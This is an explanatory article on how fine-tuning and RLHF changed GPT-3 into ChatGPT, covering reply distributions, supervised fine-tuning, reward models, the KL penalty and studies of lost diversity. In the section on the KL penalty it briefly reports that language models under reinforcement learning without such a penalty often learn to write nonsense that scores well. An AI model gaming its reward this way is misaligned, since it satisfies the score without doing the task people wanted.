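# How fine-tuning turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT: a higher average reply and a narrower spread

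## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and what a distribution of replies is

GPT-3, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, a program that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public on November 30, 2022, writes the same way and comes from a later branch of the same family of models. When a person typed a request, GPT-3 continued the text, often without answering the request, whereas ChatGPT normally answers it.

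Much of the difference comes from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. OpenAI fine-tuned its models on replies that people had written and on people's judgments of which replies were better. Useful replies became the norm. Replies to the same prompt (the text a user types in) also seem to have become more alike, and rare excellent replies may have disappeared along with the bad ones.

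### Predicting the next token

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting the model's 175 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. A model with only this kind of training is called a base model.

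To produce text, software picks one token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit. Because each pick is random, the same prompt can lead to a different reply every time.

Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called the temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" 60%, "floor" 30% and "roof" 10%. A temperature of 1 doesn't change these probabilities. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "mat" every time. The setting has little effect when the model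 is almost certain. If one token has 99.9% and the only alternative has 0.1%, the first still has about 97% at a temperature of 2.

### Why a base model often does not answer

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different goal from doing what a user wants. This training doesn't distinguish requests from other text. The post shows how two models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, began its reply with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

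GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction. On a web page, a line like this one may well belong to a list of exercises or essay topics, where the most likely next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, made this point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), comparing GPT-3's output to a guess at the pattern of a random web page. As a reply, though, the continuation is useless in the sense that it does not attempt what the user asked. A wrong or clumsy explanation of the moon landing would be a bad reply, but it would still be an attempt.

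Small changes to the prompt could greatly affect how often GPT-3 gave a usable answer. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the original GPT-3 on standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. On many of them, it gave usable answers without any worked examples, as long as the prompt ended with "Answer". When they removed that word, the share of outputs readable as an answer fell steeply on most of the datasets they tried. Ending the prompt with "Answer" makes an answer a plausible continuation of the text. For some harder tasks, such as labeling parts of speech, GPT-3 gave usable answers only when the prompt included three worked examples.

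The base model could therefore often answer already, and the difficulty was getting it to do so. OpenAI said that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, which left limited room to teach anything new. On this account, fine-tuning mostly shifts probability among replies the base model could already produce.

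### A reply as one draw from a distribution

A single reply can give a misleading picture of a model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what the list C does in a short piece of code. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, A to D, as a quiz page might, and gave no answer. The researchers chose the prompt to make a point but did not select among the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. Giving the probability of each outcome therefore describes GPT-3 better than saying it can or cannot answer the question.

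For any prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible reply. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each computed from the text before it. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. Together, the probabilities of all possible replies form the reply distribution, and each reply a user sees is one draw from it. A particular paragraph-long reply usually has a tiny probability, so it is more informative to ask how often replies of a certain kind or quality occur.

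Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers, the contractors who judged outputs, rate the overall quality of replies from 1 to 7. Suppose the model writes a hundred replies to the code question. Fifty are useless and score 1, in line with the measured half. In the rest of the example, which is invented, 45 replies are ordinary and score 4, and five are excellent and score 7. The mean quality is 2.65. The quality spread is how much scores differ from one reply to the next, measured by the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. It is large here because half of the replies are failures and half are not. The five excellent replies form the upper tail.

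A person who asks once and reads the reply depends mainly on the mean. The upper tail matters more to someone who can draw many replies and choose among them, such as a programmer who runs twenty versions of a function against a set of tests. Drawing n replies and keeping the best one is called best-of-n. In the invented distribution, the chance of getting at least one excellent reply rises from 5% with one draw to about 40% with ten. The method works only if a person or program can recognize the best reply.

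The distribution of replies depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. When Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with their fine-tuned models, two of them each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The paper reports GPT-3's results both with and without the best text they found. How much fine-tuning improved the average reply therefore depends on how well one prompts the base model. Fine-tuning also did not remove the randomness. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed as a limitation that repeated attempts at the same prompt could give different results.

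### Quality spread, content diversity and token entropy

When people write that a model's outputs have become narrower, they may mean a drop in any of three separate properties. Quality spread is how much the replies vary in quality. Content diversity is how much replies to the same prompt differ in meaning, whatever their quality. Token entropy is how uncertain the model is about the next token.

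Four imaginary models show how the average reply and the spread can each change without the other. All four receive the prompt "Name a prime number below 10" and reply with a single token.

| Model | Replies | Quality spread | Content diversity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "7" half the time, "9" half the time | High: half right, half wrong | Two numbers | An even choice |
| B | "7" half the time, "5" half the time | None: always right | Two numbers | An even choice |
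| C | "7" half the time, "seven" half the time | None: always right | One number | An even choice |
| D | "7" every time | None: always right | One number | Certainty |

From A to B, a correct number replaces a wrong one. The average quality rises and the quality spread disappears, but the model still chooses evenly between two tokens that give different numbers. From B to C, only the content narrows, since the user now gets the same number every time, in one of two spellings. From C to D, only the token entropy falls, and the user loses only a variant spelling. Whether a loss of spread is welcome depends on the step. Losing the 9 removes an error, but losing the 5 is a drawback for a user who needs several primes.

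In longer replies these properties tend to move together, because a model that gives substantial probability to fewer tokens will usually express fewer ideas. But a real model can have one property without another. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models from five families on 22,267 factual questions. The base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. Fine-tuning multiplied that number by at least 10 in every family and by as much as 35, and many of the fabricated answers had a probability of 95% or more. Low entropy, or near certainty about the next token, therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer.

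The common phrase "trade-off between diversity and quality" needs similar caution. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports such a trade-off for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The base version produced 3.15 times as many distinct meanings as the fine-tuned version, but the fine-tuned version scored 5.95 times as high on quality. Diversity here means variety of content, and quality means the average score from a reward model (a model trained to score replies as human judges would). The comparison does not show whether the good replies became closer to one another in quality, or whether the best ones became rarer. The 5.95 ratio is also hard to interpret, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is generally arbitrary.

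The term "mode collapse", which means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of reply, has the same ambiguity. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* uses it mainly for lost variety in content and style, as when a model keeps producing rhymes for a user who wants unrhymed poetry. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the research company Conjecture, defines it as a large increase in the model's confidence in its output, which means lower token entropy. A model could therefore count as collapsed under one definition but not the other.

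### The models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The path from GPT-3 to ChatGPT ran through several models. OpenAI described it in a model index for researchers, which it has since removed, and Ye and colleagues used that index to lay out the path in 2023. The models include two different base models and more than one method of fine-tuning, although their names look like version numbers of a single model.

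| Model | Starting point | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | Trained it to predict text; this is the original GPT-3 |
| InstructGPT, as in the 2022 paper | GPT-3, in three sizes | Fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Fine-tuned it on demonstrations and on top-rated model samples |
| code-davinci-002 | Undocumented link to GPT-3 | Trained it on text and code; this is the base of the GPT-3.5 series |
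| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned it on demonstrations and on top-rated model samples |
| text-davinci-003 | Described as an improved text-davinci-002 | Used reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model finished in early 2022 | Fine-tuned it on dialogues, then by reinforcement learning |

The demonstrations are replies that people wrote for the model to imitate, and training on them is called supervised fine-tuning. The top-rated samples are replies from OpenAI's own models that human labelers rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called the combination FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and trains a model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly.

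The name InstructGPT often causes confusion. In the 2022 paper, it normally means a model trained with RLHF, but OpenAI later also used it for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which learned only by imitation. In January 2022, OpenAI had already noted that the versions it offered to customers were trained slightly differently from those in the paper. So one has to check which model produced a result for "InstructGPT" before treating it as a result about reinforcement learning. Some of text-davinci-002's training examples came from other fine-tuned models, so it may have imitated habits that those models had learned through reinforcement learning.

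The step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 is the least documented part of ChatGPT's development. Ye and colleagues call code-davinci-002 a descendant of GPT-3, but they draw the link between the two series as a dashed arrow because OpenAI did not publish how their training differed. AIwire (2022) reported that December that OpenAI had not announced the GPT-3.5 series before ChatGPT appeared. The company then described it as a series of models trained on a mixture of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Many users of text-davinci-002 had assumed they were working with GPT-3.

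OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it used the same methods to train it, with slight differences in how it collected the data. People wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. OpenAI did not say which GPT-3.5 model it started from.

Some comparisons between these models therefore isolate the effect of fine-tuning much better than others. The original GPT-3 and the paper's InstructGPT share a base model, so any difference between them comes from fine-tuning. The same holds for code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. Comparing davinci with ChatGPT mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of a new base model that had seen far more code. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI warned in its index that its models might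 differ in training data even where the method was the same.

Researchers can no longer repeat most of these measurements because OpenAI withdrew davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024. OpenAI replaced davinci, the original base model, with the confusingly named davinci-002. Its *davinci-002* documentation describes such base models as "not trained with instruction following". The evidence on the withdrawn models is limited to what people recorded before the withdrawal. Later experiments on the same questions use other models, often open ones such as Llama.

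### What fine-tuning may have cost

The claim is that fine-tuning raised the average quality of replies, narrowed their spread, and may have made the best replies rarer. The evidence is strongest for the rise in the average. In direct comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The spread has received less study. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) criticizes research on generative AI in general for looking mostly at average performance. But it compares AI output with human output, so it cannot show what fine-tuning did to a base model.

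*Generative AI mode collapse* argues that fine-tuning causes a severe loss of diversity, even though it often greatly improves the default output. Casual users don't notice the loss, according to the essay, because it shows only across many outputs. The essay also argues that raising the temperature no longer yields many different attempts, so drawing repeatedly and keeping the best reply becomes less effective. The temperature claim is plausible wherever a fine-tuned model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. The claim about keeping the best reply needs more support, because the spread can narrow whether or not that method becomes less effective.

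Suppose the invented base model from earlier, which gives 50 useless replies in a hundred, 45 ordinary ones and five excellent ones, is fine-tuned in two different ways. The first version gives 90 ordinary replies and ten excellent ones, and the second gives 99 ordinary replies and one excellent one. Both have a narrower spread than the base model and a higher average, which rises from 2.65 to 4.3 in the first version and 4.03 in the second. A user who reads one reply would hardly notice the difference between the two versions. But for a user who draws ten, the chance of at least one excellent reply rises from 40% to 65% with the first version and falls to about 10% with the second.

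## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations that people had written. This step can remove most useless replies, but it can also make some good replies rarer if the examples contain little variety.

### What the contractors wrote

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor worked out what the user probably wanted and wrote a suitable reply. Ouyang and colleagues gave the contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

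The training set had 12,725 prompts with one demonstration each. Customers had submitted 1,430 of them. Contractors wrote the other 11,295, because at the time people rarely sent GPT-3 direct instructions. Many of the contractors' prompts came in groups that shared an instruction. For example, a contractor might write "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and add several tweets with the right labels. The researchers then turned these into several prompts, each asking about one tweet and using the others as worked examples.

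The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Much of the data therefore taught the model to answer briefly, often where only one answer was right. The model may have learned to be brief in general. When Ouyang and colleagues had their models continue passages from a toxicity test, labelers liked the SFT model's continuations least, and the researchers suspected they were very short or degenerate.

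Training ran for 16 epochs, or full passes through the demonstrations. For the largest model, this took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 0.13% of what GPT-3's original training used.

### Why imitation removes useless replies

SFT uses the same kind of loss as the original training. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its data, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the standard choice, called cross-entropy. For a prompt x and a demonstration made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, it is

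L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it. Only the reply's tokens count, not the prompt's. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration. A reply with a probability of 0.18, for example, has a loss of about 1.71. If the model were certain to write the demonstration word for word, the loss would be zero.

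Lowering this loss also lowers the probability of everything the contractor did not write. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Klypa and Cherednichenko show in their appendix that training pushes up the demonstrated token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. It pushes down every other token's score with a strength equal to that token's own probability, so the most probable alternatives are pushed down hardest.

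When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might give a 40% probability to "Explain" as the next token, which would start another exercise. A contractor's reply begins with "People". Training on that reply pushes "Explain" down with a strength of 0.4, and a rare alternative with a probability of 1% down with a strength of only 0.01. Contractors were writing replies to users and had no reason to continue a list of exercises, so nearly all the demonstrations push in the same direction. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the change carries over to requests that no contractor saw. Once a reply has begun like an answer, the most likely continuation is usually the rest of an answer, which the base model could already write.

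This would explain why a small dataset can have a large effect. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which the company fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very small set of texts that reflected chosen values. Human raters scored 120 samples for each model size, and the fine-tuned models came closer to the intended positions than the base models or control models trained on a similar amount of text in a similar style. The researchers wrote that they were surprised by how effective so little data was.

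The content of the examples can matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. In comparisons with the model trained on contractors' demonstrations, labelers preferred the FLAN model's output about 30% of the time and the T0 model's about 27%. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming. On customers' prompts, the model trained on demonstrations also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given a carefully written introductory text.

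### Why imitation can narrow good replies

Cross-entropy does not in itself favor narrow output. It uses the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each reply in the data, so the loss becomes very large when that probability is near zero. If the data contain four replies to a prompt equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a probability of 25%. But the loss only rewards covering replies that are in the data.

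The prompt "Name a planet in our solar system that has rings" has four right answers: Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. The one contractor who saw the prompt wrote "Saturn". The table shows an invented model before training, after light training and after many passes over the same data. The last row gives the average loss on answers from four new people, who each name a different planet.

| | Base model | Light training | Many passes |
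|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 15% | 24% | 97% |
| Jupiter | 15% | 24% | 1% |
| Uranus | 15% | 24% | 1% |
| Neptune | 15% | 24% | 1% |
| Another quiz question | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance of a right answer | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| Loss on four new people | 1.90 | 1.43 | 3.46 |

On this prompt alone, the loss treats "Neptune" and another quiz question the same way, since the contractor wrote neither. But thousands of other demonstrations also make the model less likely to reply with a quiz question, while only this one makes it less likely to say Neptune. Light training can therefore teach the model to answer without teaching it to prefer Saturn. With repeated passes over the data, the model also memorizes the contractor's answer, and the probability of three other good replies falls nearly to zero.

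A house style has a similar effect across prompts. When a small team works from the same instructions, its replies tend to share a length, a tone and a way of opening. Those habits recur in thousands of examples, just as answering the question does, and the loss doesn't distinguish the writers' habits from the requirements of the task. An excellent but unusual kind of reply can become rarer simply because nobody on the team wrote that way.

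### The overfitting that raters liked

Developers usually check for memorization by computing the loss on examples kept out of training, called the validation loss. When it starts to rise, the model is overfitting, meaning it fits the training examples at the expense of new ones, and developers usually stop training. Ouyang and colleagues held out 1,653 prompts and their demonstrations. The validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's preference ratings, so the researchers trained for 16 epochs.

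The last two columns of the planet table show how validation loss can rise while ratings improve. Between light training and many passes, the loss on new people more than doubles, because three of the four name a planet to which the model now gives a probability of only 1%. A rater who reads one reply sees an improvement, because the remaining quiz questions are gone. Validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to what other people wrote, while a rating depends only on the model's own reply, so a model can earn high ratings by always giving the same good answer.

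One would therefore expect the loss and the ratings to rise together if extra epochs concentrated the model on fewer, mostly acceptable replies. This pattern doesn't prove that they did, because Ouyang and colleagues did not report how varied the replies were after different numbers of epochs, and the loss also rises when a model becomes too confident in wrong answers. The better ratings suggest that such errors were not the main effect, but don't rule them out.

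How OpenAI chose its final SFT models also mattered. It picked the versions with the highest reward model scores, a criterion that did not favor variety, because it had found that these scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

Before the reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT, OpenAI ran a separate round of SFT with only two epochs and 10% pretraining text mixed in. It chose the training settings for a low loss on held-out data from both the demonstrations and the pretraining text. The 16-epoch models served mainly as a comparison, so any narrowing in them cannot explain narrow output from InstructGPT.

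### Learning from people and learning from top-rated samples

OpenAI's FeedME method fine-tunes a model on a mix of human demonstrations and model samples rated 7 out of 7. A contributor to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sums this up as fine-tuning on high-quality data, which is fair. The loss is the same as before, but the top-rated samples come from models instead of people.

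Training on human demonstrations can make a model likely to write things it would almost never have produced before, such as a better argument or an unfamiliar joke. A top-rated sample is something a model has already written. The samples that survive selection follow a distribution proportional to p(y) × a(y), where p(y) is the probability that this model writes reply y and a(y) is the chance that a labeler gives it a 7. Selection can therefore make a good reply more common, but it can't add one that the model never writes, because p(y) is zero for that reply.

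With enough samples, the method can preserve variety well. The invented base model names each of the four planets 15% of the time. If labelers give a 7 to every correct answer and to nothing else, the filter removes the quiz questions, and each planet makes up 25% of the remaining samples. A contractor asked for one demonstration would probably have written "Saturn", the planet best known for its rings.

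The result depends on how many samples one draws and keeps. A good reply with a probability of 2% will be missing from ten draws about 82% of the time. Keeping only the best sample per prompt brings back the problem of having only one demonstration. If labelers reserve the 7 for replies in a familiar style, a(y) is low for all other replies and the selection removes them. If the samples come from a model whose replies are already narrow, the new model also learns from narrow data.

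### Two studies from 2026

Klypa and Cherednichenko measured what ordinary SFT does to six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Three of them, Mistral-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B, were base models in the strict sense. The researchers trained the models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-written replies, and in a separate run on UltraFeedback. From UltraFeedback they kept only the model reply to each prompt that an AI judge had rated highest, 57,400 replies in all. They trained for one epoch and then sampled ten replies to each test prompt, cut off at 64 tokens.

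The diversity measure is Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases the replies to one prompt share, so a higher score means less variety. Another language model rated the quality of the replies from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for the three base models on 129 short questions and requests.

| | Mistral-12B | OLMo-2-13B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, base model | 12.7 | 13.9 | 8.4 |
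| Overlap after Alpaca | 44.5 | 45.0 | 35.9 |
| Overlap after UltraFeedback | 45.1 | 43.9 | 32.0 |
| Quality, base model | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Quality after Alpaca | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Quality after UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Overlap at least tripled in every case. For Mistral and OLMo, it rose about as much after training on UltraFeedback, which did not change average quality, as after training on Alpaca, which improved it. Replies can therefore become more alike without improving on average. On a second test, in which models wrote endings for 100 short stories, Alpaca training raised the quality of all six models and roughly doubled the overlap for five. Qwen-3-8B's overlap instead fell slightly, from an already high 24.9 to 22.3. Its makers had trained it further before release, and it kept trying to reason step by step instead of continuing the story.

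For example, after Alpaca training, Mistral-12B told only five different jokes in ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke." Four of the replies were about a chicken going to a séance, and three were about why scientists don't trust atoms.

The study provides limited evidence about good replies. Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, so a base model whose replies are off topic in ten different ways scores as highly varied. Some of the lost variety may have been useless. The quality figures are averages for each prompt, so they don't show how much quality varied among replies to the same prompt or how good the best ones were.

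Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the reduced variety in replies to two processes. During fine-tuning, the model learns the common patterns in the new data and neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of what it learned in its original training. They found that altered losses, each meant to counter one of these processes, preserved more variety. This evidence is indirect, because one of these losses is equivalent, as they prove, to ordinary cross-entropy on temperature-adjusted probabilities, and such a change could spread out a model's replies whatever had narrowed them.

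Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare a model with the people whose answers it learns from, using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the people's. The model is as varied as the people when R is 1, less varied when R is above 1, and more varied when R is below 1.

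They derive a formula for the average of R over many training runs on fresh samples of data:

average R = 1 + (V + B + A) / C

Here C is the people's collision probability, V measures how much the trained models differ from run to run, and B is the squared distance between the average model and the people. V and B can't be negative, so they can only make the model's answers narrower. A is positive if the average model gives extra probability to answers that are common among the people. It is negative if the model gives those answers too little probability, which can make the model too varied.

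The planet example shows the role of V. Suppose people name the four planets equally often, the contractor picks one at random, and the model memorizes it completely. Averaged over many runs, the models give each planet 25%, as people do, so B and A are zero. But each model always names the planet it memorized, so its collision probability is 1 instead of 0.25, and R is 4. A training method that favors no answer can still produce a narrow model, only because there was so little data.

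To test this on human data, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models that already followed instructions on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, education and other traits, then asked a multiple-choice question. Before this fine-tuning, three models' answers varied too little on every survey, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, began with a ratio close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made its answers much narrower, with a ratio as high as 2.22 on one survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

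The test was repeated on programming problems. The models were trained on correct solutions that people had submitted, and programs were compared by their structure. At the start, two models wrote programs that varied too little, and two wrote programs that varied too much.

| Model | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
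| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |

All four ended closer to 1, though gemma-2-2b-it was already very close to it. The figures for Qwen3.5-4B are less reliable because the comparison leaves out any output that is not valid Python. Only 13.5% of its outputs were valid before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards.

### Whether the findings conflict

The measurements are compatible because Klypa and Cherednichenko compare the fine-tuned model with the model before training, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the source of the training data. A model that starts out more varied than its data will become narrower as it learns to match them. Most prompts in Alpaca and the filtered UltraFeedback have only one reply, so those datasets can't show how varied the replies to a given prompt should be. The early narrowing of Qwen3.5-2B also fits the idea that models trained on little data miss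 the rarer answers.

Klypa and Cherednichenko interpret the loss of diversity as an inherent characteristic of the standard SFT pipeline, while Skobelev and colleagues deny that SFT inherently pushes diversity in either direction. Both can be right if the pipeline includes the usual practice of collecting one polished reply per prompt. The loss function does not require narrowing, but the data developers normally use make it likely.

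In the survey experiment, the 3,000 examples were spread over dozens or hundreds of questions and many kinds of respondent, so the models had seen at most one answer to nearly every exact prompt. Their answers still became suitably varied, presumably because similar respondents had given different answers to the same question. One example per prompt may therefore be enough if the examples for similar prompts differ. The short list of possible answers to a survey question also helps. An essay or a story has far more acceptable versions, and 3,000 examples may be much too few to represent them. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's collision probability must approach the people's as the model fits them better, but they note that this guarantee becomes weak for long replies, where small errors at each token add up.

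OpenAI's demonstrations were more like Alpaca's data than the survey data. A small team wrote one reply per prompt, following a common set of instructions, and many prompts came from the same template. Both studies suggest that SFT on such data would narrow GPT-3's replies. It is harder to tell how much of a finished chatbot's sameness comes from this step, and stage-by-stage measurements on open models such as Olmo 3 provide more direct evidence. Developers who want to keep more variety could change the loss, and the survey results suggest they could also collect demonstrations from people who would answer differently.

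## The reward model and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to match example replies, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train GPT-3 on people's judgments of model-written replies. Reinforcement learning trains the model only to raise its score from the reward model, which it can do by concentrating on a few high-scoring replies.

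### From rankings to a score

For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. Most of the replies came from SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. Four replies make six pairs and nine make 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts gave about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

The reward model is itself a language model. OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the score r(x, y) of reply y to prompt x. If a labeler preferred reply A to reply B, the loss for that pair is

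loss = −ln σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The function σ turns a score difference d into a probability. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the reward model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training averages the loss over all the pairs from a ranking.

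Only differences between scores affect the reward model's loss, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, because one reply can appear in as many as eight pairs. They prevented this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

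### Raising the average score

For reinforcement learning, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model receives a customer's prompt and writes a reply at a temperature of 1, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, predicts the score. PPO raises the probabilities of the reply's tokens if the actual score is higher than predicted and lowers them if it is lower. To keep training stable, PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update. OpenAI repeated this for 256,000 replies, roughly eight for each of about 31,000 prompts. For the largest model, this training took about 12 times as much computing power as the 16-epoch SFT run.

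Like OpenAI's FeedME method, PPO can't reinforce a good reply that the model never writes. But PPO also makes poor replies less likely, and it draws new samples as the model changes, so a reply that has become more common gets more chances to be reinforced.

Suppose an SFT model answers the question about a planet with rings by naming Saturn, Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune equally often. The reward model scores Saturn 0.1 higher than the others, which corresponds to only a 52.5% predicted chance that a labeler prefers Saturn to Jupiter. Always answering "Saturn" still raises the average score by 0.075, so if only the average score counts, the best possible model always gives that answer.

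A more accurate reward model would not prevent this collapse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximizing a reward leads to collapse even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximizing the expected reward of finished outputs, and argues that this is why it persists even with careful tuning.

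### The KL penalty and the pretraining term

OpenAI did not maximize the score alone. The full InstructGPT objective is

objective = E[r(x, y) − β ln(p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[ln p(z)]

Here E means an average. The first average is over customers' prompts x and the replies y that the current model p writes to them, and the second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

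The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the current model with p_SFT, the two-epoch SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. If a reply is ten times as probable under the current model as under p_SFT, the penalty subtracts 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points, from its reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports from earlier experiments that without such a penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up writing nonsense that scores well.

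The penalty does less to preserve variety among short answers. In the planet example, always answering "Saturn" gives a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, and a penalty of 0.028, which is less than the 0.075 gained in score. At the exact optimum, the other three planets would together have only about 2% of the probability, even though labelers barely prefer Saturn. The penalty has more effect on longer replies because it adds up over tokens. If each of a reply's 100 tokens becomes 1.5 times as probable, the penalty is about 0.81, which cancels most of a one-point gain in score. These figures describe the optimum, and real training may stop well before reaching it.

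The penalty is also lopsided. It becomes very large if the model often writes something that the SFT model would almost never write, but it stays limited if the model drops a reply that the SFT model often gave. Cross-entropy, the SFT loss, has the opposite bias, since it grows without limit as the probability of a reply in the data approaches zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar comparison between pretraining and human approval. Human approval depends on whether a person might say what the model says, but it doesn't ensure that the model says everything a person might.

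The term with γ, the pretraining term, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The extra term reduced these declines on every test without much effect on labelers' preferences. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests used for this comparison. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 itself, rather than from the SFT model, gave similar results.

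The pretraining term is a form of cross-entropy, so it discourages the model from giving very low probability to text that might occur. But it applies to ordinary text, not to replies to customers' prompts. A model could satisfy it by continuing web pages in varied ways and still answer every request in the same way.

### What a score cannot express

The reward model scores each reply separately, without taking into account the other replies that the language model might have given. If ten users ask for a joke, the average score is highest when all ten get the highest-scoring joke, even if a person who saw all ten replies would much prefer ten different jokes that were each slightly worse.

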